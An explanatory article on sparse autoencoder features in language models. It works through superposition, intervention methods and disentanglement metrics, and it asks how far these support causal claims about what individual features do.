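# Sparse autoencoder features and causal claims about language models

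## Neurons, features and how their effects are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call the units of this small network features. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into pieces a person can understand. Most neurons in language models are hard to use as such pieces because they mix several unrelated concepts, and changing one neuron changes several things at once. Researchers hope that features separate these concepts, so that they can change one feature, watch the output, and say what a single concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, contributes to it.

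That last step is a causal claim. How far it holds depends on what an SAE does to a model's internal state and what researchers measure when they change a feature.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To do this, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention blocks, which carry information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform each position separately. Every block takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the choice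 of vector matters because the residual stream accumulates information from all earlier blocks, while the output of one block holds only that block's contribution.

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation, but papers differ on which activations they include. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers just after the nonlinearity are the block's hidden units, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) calls neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any coordinate, including those of the residual stream and of a block's output.

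The difference between residual stream coordinates and MLP hidden units affects how much a comparison between neurons and features can show. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the architecture does not favor any particular set of coordinates for the residual stream. One could multiply a residual stream vector by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with different coordinates. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual units. So a hidden unit with no particular meaning needs an explanation in a way that a meaningless residual stream coordinate does not.

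### Why neurons mix concepts

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. It assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. With a little overlap, a model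 can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons. The overlap causes interference, because a concept that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of the concepts it overlaps with. Interference does little harm when concepts are sparse (rarely present), because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out the weak signals.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks on synthetic data to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape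 of a pentagon. Other runs produced triangles and tetrahedra. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on/off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two concepts. A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has underlying directions that each represent a single concept.

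### A worked example in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons and three concepts can show how superposition affects an experiment. The concepts' directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is twice the second direction, or about (−1, 1.73). Both neurons are non-zero even though only one concept is present.

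Later layers can read a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products). Here the three readings are −1, 2 and −1. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU would set them to zero. The table gives the readings after three possible edits.

| Edit | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
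|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1.73 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract 2 × the second direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the first neuron changes all three readings and leaves most of the second concept in place. Zeroing the second neuron is worse, because it makes the third concept appear at strength 0.5 although it was absent. Subtracting the second direction removes only the second concept's contribution, including the interference it caused. For example, if the first concept had also been present at strength 1, the activation would have been (0, 1.73), and the same subtraction would have left (1, 0), which is the first concept by itself.

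Zeroing the first neuron when only the second concept is present also produces that sum, (0, 1.73). The later layers therefore receive the same input whether an experimenter zeroes that neuron or adds the first concept to the text. Any change in the output would be a real effect of the edit, but it would be very weak evidence about what the neuron "does".

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

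In the example the three directions were given. In a real model nobody knows them, and the SAE's task is to find them from activations alone. It works on an activation x in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are learned offsets. The ReLU sets most entries of f to zero, and the features with positive entries are the active ones. The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

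x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, a vector of length 1 in the same space as x. A feature has two parts, an encoder that determines when it is active and a direction that it adds to the activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same vector for both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, while Bricken and colleagues learned them separately.

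Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small on a very large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total activity of the features, weighted by the constant λ. The triangle shows why reconstruction alone is not enough. Its three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) rebuild exactly the same activation. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so training favours the sparse set. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match.

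There are usually many more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP hidden units, and mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 features. One of that SAE's features is active mainly on Arabic script. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through single neurons would have missed it. Human raters also find features easier to interpret than neurons, on average. The SAE's training loss does not include the model's output, so a feature could describe a pattern in the text that the model never uses. This also makes experiments on the output a fair test of a feature, because training did not optimise for their result.

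The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the strengths it should only be selecting. In the triangle, with only the second concept present, the loss for an SAE that uses the right direction at strength f is (2 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the best strength is 1.8 and not the true 2. Later designs mostly differ in how they avoid this:

- A ReLU SAE is the version just described, in which every positive value counts as active and the L1 penalty keeps such values few.
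- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on GPT-4, keeps the k largest values for each activation and zeroes the rest, with no penalty at all.
- A JumpReLU SAE, the proposal of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes each value below a learned threshold, leaves values above it untouched, and carries a penalty on the number of active features.

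Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) loosen the TopK rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying its limit on active features across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can have more than others.

None of these designs rebuilds activations perfectly. What remains is the error term, ε = x − x̂, and with it the decomposition becomes exact:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the error term accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations. The triangle shows how such errors can arise. Suppose an SAE's encoder and decoder both use the three correct directions, and its offsets are zero. When only the second concept is present, at strength 2, the encoder computes (−1, 2, −1), the ReLU leaves (0, 2, 0), and the reconstruction is perfect. When the first concept is also present, at strength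 1, the activation is (0, 1.73) and the encoder computes (0, 1.5, −1.5). Only the second feature is then active, at 1.5 instead of 2. The reconstruction is (−0.75, 1.30), which leaves an error term of (0.75, 0.43) that includes the missing first concept.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out what a feature does, a researcher runs the model up to some layer, edits the activation there, and lets the rest of the model run on the edited version. If the feature has strength fᵢ and the researcher wants it to have strength fᵢ′, the edit is

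x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero, or to its average over a set of texts. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic-script feature, the model became worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script and slightly better at predicting a full stop. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature for possessives and words like "let's".

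Patching sets a feature to the strength it has on another input. Unlike zero, this is a strength that the feature actually takes on a comparable text. Cunningham and colleagues used an unfinished sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the natural next word is "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in Bob's place, saved the feature strengths, and copied some of them into the run on the first sentence. They then measured how close this brought the predictions to those for the Vanessa sentence.

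In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction, often a large one, to push the output towards a concept. Bricken and colleagues did something similar. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic-script feature at its highest observed strength, and let the model continue the text. They took the result as support for their interpretation of the feature.

All these edits start from x and leave the error term ε unchanged. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction x̂′ also deletes ε, so nobody can tell how much of the change in the output comes from the feature and how much from the deletion. The deletion can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The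 same SAE scores 98.2% on a less strict measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by zeroing the activation.

In the triangle example, suppose the two concepts have strengths 1 and 2 and a researcher ablates the second feature. If the researcher passes on only the reconstruction, the later layers receive (0, 0), and the first concept is lost as well as the second. If the researcher adds the error term back, they receive (0.75, 0.43) and the readings are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the second concept is gone but most of the first remains. Adding the error back also guarantees that an edit that changes no feature has no effect. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee that the edited activation resembles anything the model would normally produce.

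### The indirect effect and its estimates

Measuring an effect requires a number that summarises the output. Take the text "The parents", after which a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A natural measure is

m = log P("is") − log P("are")

which is negative here. Now take a second text, "The parent", for which m should be positive. Marks and colleagues call the first text the clean input and the second the patch input. The indirect effect of a component a (a neuron, a feature or an error term) is the change in m when the model runs on the clean input but a takes the value that it has on the patch input:

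IE = m(clean input, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean input)

Suppose that after "The parents" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.02 (the numbers are invented), so m is about −2.3. A researcher lowers a feature for plural nouns to its strength on "The parent", and the probabilities become 0.10 and 0.05. This raises m to about −0.7, so the indirect effect of the feature is +1.6. The word "indirect" comes from the study of causal mediation. Changing the subject from plural to singular affects the model's prediction of the verb through many routes, and the indirect effect measures only the part that goes through a.

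Computing it exactly takes a separate run of the model for every component. Marks and colleagues trained an SAE for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features apiece. That makes nearly 590,000 features, each of which can have a different effect at every token position. They therefore estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. The gradient of m with respect to a measures how fast m changes as a begins to move away from its clean value. Multiplying it by the full distance to the patch value gives a first-order estimate:

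IE ≈ (gradient of m at the clean value) · (patch value − clean value)

A feature's gradient is the dot product of its direction dᵢ and the gradient with respect to the whole activation. Two forward runs and one backward run of the model give the estimates for all components at once.

The estimate is good when m changes in proportion to a, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, suppose m stays at 0 until a exceeds 1 and then rises one for one with a. If a is 0 on the clean input and 2 on the patch input, the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at the clean value is 0. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slope over several points on the straight line between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 2, the slope is 1 at the five points above 1 and 0 at the rest (taking it as 0 at the corner itself). The average slope is therefore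 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 inputs in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points were clearly better there, and the researchers used them for their main results. This method takes more computing time, which grows with the number of points and the depth of the model, because two components cannot share a calculation when one feeds into the other.

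Each estimate is for one particular change to a feature, and a different change to the same feature can give a very different number. When there is no second text to compare with, Marks and colleagues replace the patch value with zero to estimate the effect of ablating the feature. For example, if a feature is equally active on singular and plural nouns, patching it from "The parents" to "The parent" has no effect, even if the model could not choose a verb without it. Ablating the feature might change the output a great deal.

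## What it means for features to be disentangled

Many papers call SAE features "disentangled" because each seems to represent a separate concept. The word covers at least six properties. Some concern the texts on which a feature is active, and others concern the model's output after a researcher changes the feature. A feature can have some of these properties without having the rest.

### Origins in representation learning

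The term "disentangled" comes from representation learning, which trains networks to turn data such as images into short vectors, or codes. Researchers in this field often generate images from a few known factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position, and check whether each number in the code varies with only one factor. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) dated the idea to at least Schmidhuber's work in 1992, but found that the field still had no agreed definition.

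The definition they proposed starts from changes to the world. In their main example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up or down, and change colour. A code for this world is disentangled if it splits into three parts and each kind of change affects only its own part. For two kinds of change, a and b, and a code with parts u and v, the condition is

(a, b) · (u, v) = (a · u, b · v)

where the dot stands for applying a change.

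Whether a code meets this condition depends on which changes one chooses to separate. A code with one part for position and one for colour meets the condition if position counts as a single concept, but does not if horizontal and vertical position count as two. Some factors, such as rotations about different axes, cannot be separated at all. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order, so no code can have an independent part for each axis.

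The definition also lets a part have several dimensions, such as red, green and blue values for colour. Many researchers wanted a single number for each factor instead. The disagreement matters for SAEs because experiments usually change one feature at a time.

### Monosemanticity

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. To test this, a person or a language model reads texts on which the feature is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a successful prediction shows only that the description is associated with the feature's activity. They also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure.

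Monosemanticity is a fairly weak property. A feature active only on the word "was" is monosemantic, even though it misses most sentences in the past tense. The Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues would still be monosemantic if fifty other features were active on Arabic script too. Whether a feature counts as monosemantic also depends on which concepts we use. A feature active on French and Spanish responds to two concepts if we count individual languages, but only one if we count language families.

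### Correlational disentanglement

Researchers can replace such judgements with scores if they have labels for a list of concepts. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) generated 200,000 images of a teapot from five factors (two viewing angles and three colour values) and had several models encode each image in ten numbers. They then trained regressors to predict each factor from the ten numbers and recorded how important each number was for each prediction. The same procedure works for an SAE, with features in place of the ten numbers and concepts in place of factors.

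Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of feature i for predicting concept j. The disentanglement of feature i depends on how its importance divides among the K concepts. With pᵢⱼ as the share that goes to concept j, so that the shares of one feature add up to 1,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where the logarithm has base K. The score is 1 if the feature matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Suppose that a feature has shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 over three concepts. The three terms are about −0.086, −0.136 and −0.136, so the disentanglement is about 0.64. To score a whole set of features, Eastwood and Williams weight each one by its total importance, so that features with no bearing on any concept hardly count.

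Completeness turns the question round and asks how many features share one concept. With qᵢⱼ as the share of concept j's total importance that belongs to feature i,

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

where the base is now the number of features. If 10 of 1,000 features share a concept equally, each of the ten terms is 0.1 × (−⅓), and the completeness is about 0.67. In an SAE with 32,768 features, the same ten-way split scores 0.78. A fairly high completeness can therefore belong to a concept of which any single feature carries only a tenth.

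Eastwood and Williams use a third score, informativeness, to measure whether the features contain all the concepts, which the other two scores don't measure. It depends on the regressor's prediction error. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds the size of the code and explicitness, which is high when a simple regressor is enough. The choice of regressor also affects the other scores. For one of the teapot models, a standard variational autoencoder, average disentanglement was 0.67 with a sparse linear regressor and 0.86 with a random forest.

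The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is simpler. For each of n concepts, one finds the feature whose activity fᵢ correlates best with the concept's label zⱼ, and then averages the correlations:

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(fᵢ, zⱼ)|

Some versions of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) match each feature to at most one concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, choose the best feature on one set of sentences and compute its correlation on another. This is a sensible precaution because, with many features, some will match a concept by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, show that for m random features and n samples, the MCC is on the order of √(2 ln m / n). With 32,768 random features, the MCC is about 0.14 for 1,000 sentences and 0.46 for 100.

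A high MCC can also come from concepts that tend to occur together. If a feature is the sum of two equally variable concepts with correlation r, its correlation with each of them is √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.71 when the concepts are uncorrelated but 0.97 when r is 0.9. In synthetic tests, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found MCCs of up to 0.97 for codes that mixed strongly correlated factors. The disentanglement score tended to be too low when factors were correlated, and it was perfect for a code that had lost nine of ten factors.

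All these scores cover only the concepts the researcher has labeled. If the labels are tense, voice, sentiment and domain, a feature that responds to both the past tense and HTTP requests can have a disentanglement score of 1 even though it is polysemantic.

### Identifiability

Scores like these rate one particular set of features. Identifiability concerns the method that produced the set, and asks whether the data and the method's assumptions leave room for a different answer. In the standard definition, a process g turns the concepts z into data and an encoder f turns the data into features. The concepts are identifiable up to a class of transformations if

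f(g(z)) = h(z)

for some h in that class. The strictest class in common use lets h change only the order and scale of the concepts. A looser class lets each feature be a smooth, invertible function of one concept, and another allows any invertible linear mixture.

The class greatly affects what a researcher can do with a single feature. Suppose a method always returns the features z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two concepts. A linear probe can recover both concepts from the two features together, so the method identifies them up to linear mixing. But each feature depends equally on both concepts, so its disentanglement is 0.

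A method can also find the right features without identifying them. Eastwood and Williams note that if the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose distribution is the same in every direction, one can recover the factors only up to a rotation. A run might return the true axes by chance and score perfectly against the labels, but any other rotation would fit the data equally well, so nobody could tell without labels that the run had found the true axes. Theorems on when SAE features are unique therefore rely on further assumptions.

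Even a unique answer can depend on the level of description. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two quantities can vary freely. A feature that tracks voltage is correct, but so is a set of features containing only temperature and current. Which description is better depends on its use and can't be determined from the features alone.

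### Changing the input or changing the feature

A feature that correlates well with one concept can still react to others. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, test for this by holding one factor fixed, changing the others, and recording the largest shift in the feature's average value. Their interventional robustness score is

1 − (largest shift with the feature's own factor fixed) / (largest shift when every factor can change)

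with both shifts averaged over the settings of the fixed factors. If a feature for size can move by 2 units in general but only by 0.5 while the size stays the same, its robustness is 0.75.

In this test, researchers set the factors themselves, which removes correlations that come only from how the data was collected. For example, a 3D printer might produce certain shapes only in certain colours. A feature for shape would then correlate with colour, even though painting an object would not change the feature.

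Suter and colleagues applied the score to 50 code variables from five image models. On average, one of these variables changed almost linearly with an object's size. It ranked in the top 18% on a score based on Eastwood and Williams's method and in the top 33% on one based on mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changes in the object's position or orientation could shift it considerably.

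Correlation and robustness tests measure how a feature responds to changes in the input, but not how the output responds when the feature is ablated, patched or steered. Success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on the other. If an SAE had perfect correlation and robustness scores, swapping the decoder directions of its tense and sentiment features would leave those scores unchanged, because they depend only on the encoder, but steering the "tense" feature would then change sentiment. Training rules out a swap this crude because it would ruin the reconstruction, but training does not check what each direction does in the later layers.

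### Selectivity and independence

Mueller and colleagues define two scores for the effects of features on the output. They generate sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, find the feature that correlates best with each value of each concept, and steer it by setting it to a multiple of its highest activity. A probe (a simple classifier) on the model's last layer then measures how much each value's log-odds change. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. If Sᵢⱼ is the change for concept j when the researchers steer the feature for concept i, then

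selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums run over the other concepts j and exclude alternative values of the same concept, because making a text more scientific should make it less like fantasy.

Each score is the target effect divided by the sum of the other effects, so it can exceed 1. If steering shifts the target by 2.0 and three other concepts by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the selectivity is 1.0, meaning the unwanted effects together are as large as the intended one. In the text, Mueller and colleagues describe the denominator as the sum of the whole row or column, which would include the target and give 0.5 here. But their formulas exclude the target, and some of their reported scores exceed 1.

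The scores also depend on how many concepts the researchers measure. If the target concept shifts by 2.0 and every other concept shifts by 0.25, the selectivity is 2.0 with four other concepts and about 1.1 with seven. Adding a concept can never raise the score, so a comparison between two SAEs is fair only if both are scored on the same list of concepts.

Selectivity and independence can come apart, as in this table of invented shifts in log-odds:

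| Feature steered | Shift in tense | Shift in sentiment | Shift in domain | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Sentiment | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Domain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| **Independence** | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | |

The tense feature changes almost nothing except tense, so a researcher who steers it can attribute the result to tense with some confidence. But tense has an independence of only 1.0, because the sentiment feature shifts it nearly as much as the tense feature does. The sentiment feature, by contrast, has large side effects, but the other features hardly affect sentiment.

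### Disjointness

Two features are disjoint if the effect of changing both equals the sum of their separate effects. For concept i and the features of concepts i and j, the condition is

effect on i of steering both = Sᵢᵢ + Sⱼᵢ

Mueller and colleagues use log-odds here because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose two edits each add 2 to the log-odds of a concept with a probability of 0.5. Either edit alone raises the probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. Adding the two separate increases to the original 0.5 would give 1.26.

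The triangle of three concept directions in two dimensions can distinguish disjointness from selectivity. If only one concept is ever present at a time, an SAE with the correct directions recovers every concept's strength exactly, and its MCC is 1. If we then steer from an activation of (0, 0) by adding twice a feature's direction, we get the three readings in the table, shown first as plain dot products and then after a ReLU.

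| Features steered | Linear readings | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Second | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| First and second | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |

If the output depends on the linear readings, each feature has a selectivity of only 2/(1 + 1) = 1.0, but the two are perfectly disjoint because each reading in the last row is the sum of the two above it. If the output depends on the readings after the ReLU, each feature alone affects only its own concept, so its selectivity is unlimited. But steering both features raises the second concept by 1 instead of the expected 2, so they are not disjoint.

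Additive effects are also poor evidence that two features occupy separate parts of the activation space. If the log-odds depended linearly on the activation, any two features would have additive effects, even two with the same direction. Mueller and colleagues found near-perfect disjointness in SAEs whose features often had low selectivity.

### What evidence each property needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. From lowest to highest, its rungs are associations in observed data, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened on a particular input. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The table shows how this rule applies to the claim that the effect of changing a feature is the effect of changing one concept.

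| Property | Evidence needed | Does the claim require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Activations, and a judge who reads the texts | Only if the claim is also about the concept in the input |
| Correlational disentanglement | Activations and known concept labels | No, but it helps to find a candidate feature |
| Identifiability | Activations and assumptions about how concepts produce them; labels to check the result | Only if the claim is that the model itself has this unit, and not just one SAE |
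| Selectivity | Interventions on the feature, and labels to measure several concepts in the output | Yes |
| Independence | Interventions on the features of several concepts, and labels | Only if the claim is that no other concept's feature has much effect on this concept |
| Disjointness | Interventions on features separately and together, and labels | Only if the claim extends to changing several features at once |

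## The argument from separated features to causal claims

The argument for drawing causal conclusions from features has five premises. Researchers seldom write them out together.

1. A model represents each concept as a direction, and each activation is a sum of a few of these directions. A concept that needs several dimensions at once would be a counterexample.
2. An SAE finds the directions that the model uses. This would be false if an SAE returned the wrong directions in a test where researchers knew the right ones, or if two SAEs trained on the same activations disagreed.
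3. Each feature stands for one concept. A feature that is active on unrelated kinds of text would refute this.
4. Later layers use the feature as one unit, so changing it changes one thing in the output. It would count against this if changing the feature had no effect, or if it changed other concepts as well.
5. An effect measured on some inputs holds on others. This fails if the effect disappears or reverses on new prompts.

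The first three premises don't imply the fourth, which researchers can test directly by measuring a feature's selectivity. The first three matter because an SAE can have millions of features. If features that represent one concept reliably affected only that concept, researchers could infer what each feature does from a description of the texts on which it is active, without running an experiment for each one. But researchers who relied on this argument instead of experiments wouldn't notice if a premise were false.

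For neurons, the same argument fails at premise 3. Suppose a researcher takes the polysemantic hidden unit that responds to Korean and to three unrelated kinds of text, sets it to zero on Korean text, and finds that the model becomes worse at predicting Korean. The model may use the neuron to represent Korean, or the neuron may only signal that the text is one of these four kinds, with other neurons indicating which. The edit may also have produced an activation that later layers treat as a different concept, as in the triangle example, where zeroing a neuron was equivalent to adding a concept. The result of raising the neuron's activation on neutral text is no clearer, since nothing determines which of the four concepts the researcher has added. The neuron affects the model's predictions on Korean text, but we can't infer from this what the concept "Korean" contributes to the output.

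### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A "robust causal connection" between a feature and a concept can mean several things. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues distinguish these meanings using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and checks whether an internal representation h, such as the strength of a feature, predicts the label:

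p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations h, the researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer represents or computes refusal. Earlier layers might encode another concept, such as the topic of weapons, that affects both h and the decision to refuse.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, runs the rest of the model, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" marks a value that the researcher set rather than observed. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. Edits elsewhere might also change refusal, so the result does not establish that h is *the* refusal mechanism. The edit also might not work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

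A counterfactual concerns a single case. For example, if a language model complied with a harmful prompt, a researcher might ask which change to h would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, an account of how the variables depend on one another.

An average effect cannot replace this last kind of evidence. Suppose an edit raises the number of refusals on 100 prompts from 40 to 70. It may have turned 30 cases of compliance into refusals, or it may have turned 50 cases of compliance into refusals and 20 refusals into compliance. In the second case, it would be wrong to say that the edit makes refusal more likely on every prompt.

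Researchers can edit an activation and run the network again on the same prompt, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial. The second run shows what the model would have done with that edit. To learn from it whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, we would also have to know that the edit changes this recognition and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that neither descriptions of a feature nor interventions on it can determine its meaning.

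If a feature has a robust causal connection to a concept, changing the feature changes that concept in the output and little else. This holds for individual inputs as well as on average, and it continues to hold on new inputs. Training an SAE provides much weaker evidence, because it shows only an association: a sparse set of directions can reconstruct the activations.

### The evidence of 2023 and 2024

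Three early studies made the argument persuasive. Researchers have since tested it more strictly, so the early results are best read as an account of why SAEs became popular.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability of features with that of other directions in the residual stream, using 150 directions from each method. A language model described each direction, and the score was the correlation between the activity predicted from the description and the actual activity. In the early layers, features scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer features were hardly better than the alternatives. The researchers thought the scoring might partly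 explain this, because late features are often best described by their effect on the output, which the scoring ignored.

These scores test premise 3 only indirectly, because a polysemantic feature can score well if its description lists its meanings. For example, of five features the researchers listed as examples, the one with the highest score (0.57) had a description covering the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns.

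Their patching experiment with Alice, Bob and Vanessa is closer to premise 4. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they used a search algorithm to rank features by how much patching them helped reproduce the predictions for the Vanessa sentence, averaged over 50 examples. Features needed fewer patches and smaller edits than principal components to come equally close to those predictions. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, the sparser SAEs could not come as close in the end, because they rebuilt the activations less accurately. The experiment did not include neurons, and it measured only the distance to the target predictions. A feature that helped with this task could also have affected many other behaviours.

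Bricken and colleagues compared features with MLP neurons, which is a harder test than comparing them with residual stream coordinates. One of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. A polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic if one reads only the texts that activate it most, so he saw examples from the whole range of activity, divided into intervals. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. This is strong evidence that features come closer to satisfying premise 3 than neurons do, although it depends on the judgement of one person, who was also an author.

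A second test connected a feature's inputs with its outputs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, received a description based only on the texts on which a feature was active, and judged whether particular tokens were among those the feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons (guessing would give 50%). This is direct evidence for the step from premise 3 to premise 4, since a description of the input helped to predict an effect on the output. But the test covered only the tokens that a feature promotes most, so it could not detect side effects on other concepts.

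The Arabic-script feature shows how well a single feature can pick out one kind of text. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its strength is above 5. The researchers suggested that weak, inconsistent activity might mean that a feature's direction is slightly off from the right one, which would be a small failure of premise 2. To check whether features merely reflect patterns in the text, they also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE. Many of the new features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The original features therefore depend on what the model learned.

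These results come from a one-layer transformer, where a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is almost linear. This made premise 4 easy to satisfy, because there were no later layers where a feature could combine with others. The researchers acknowledged that their findings were therefore less likely to generalise to deeper models.

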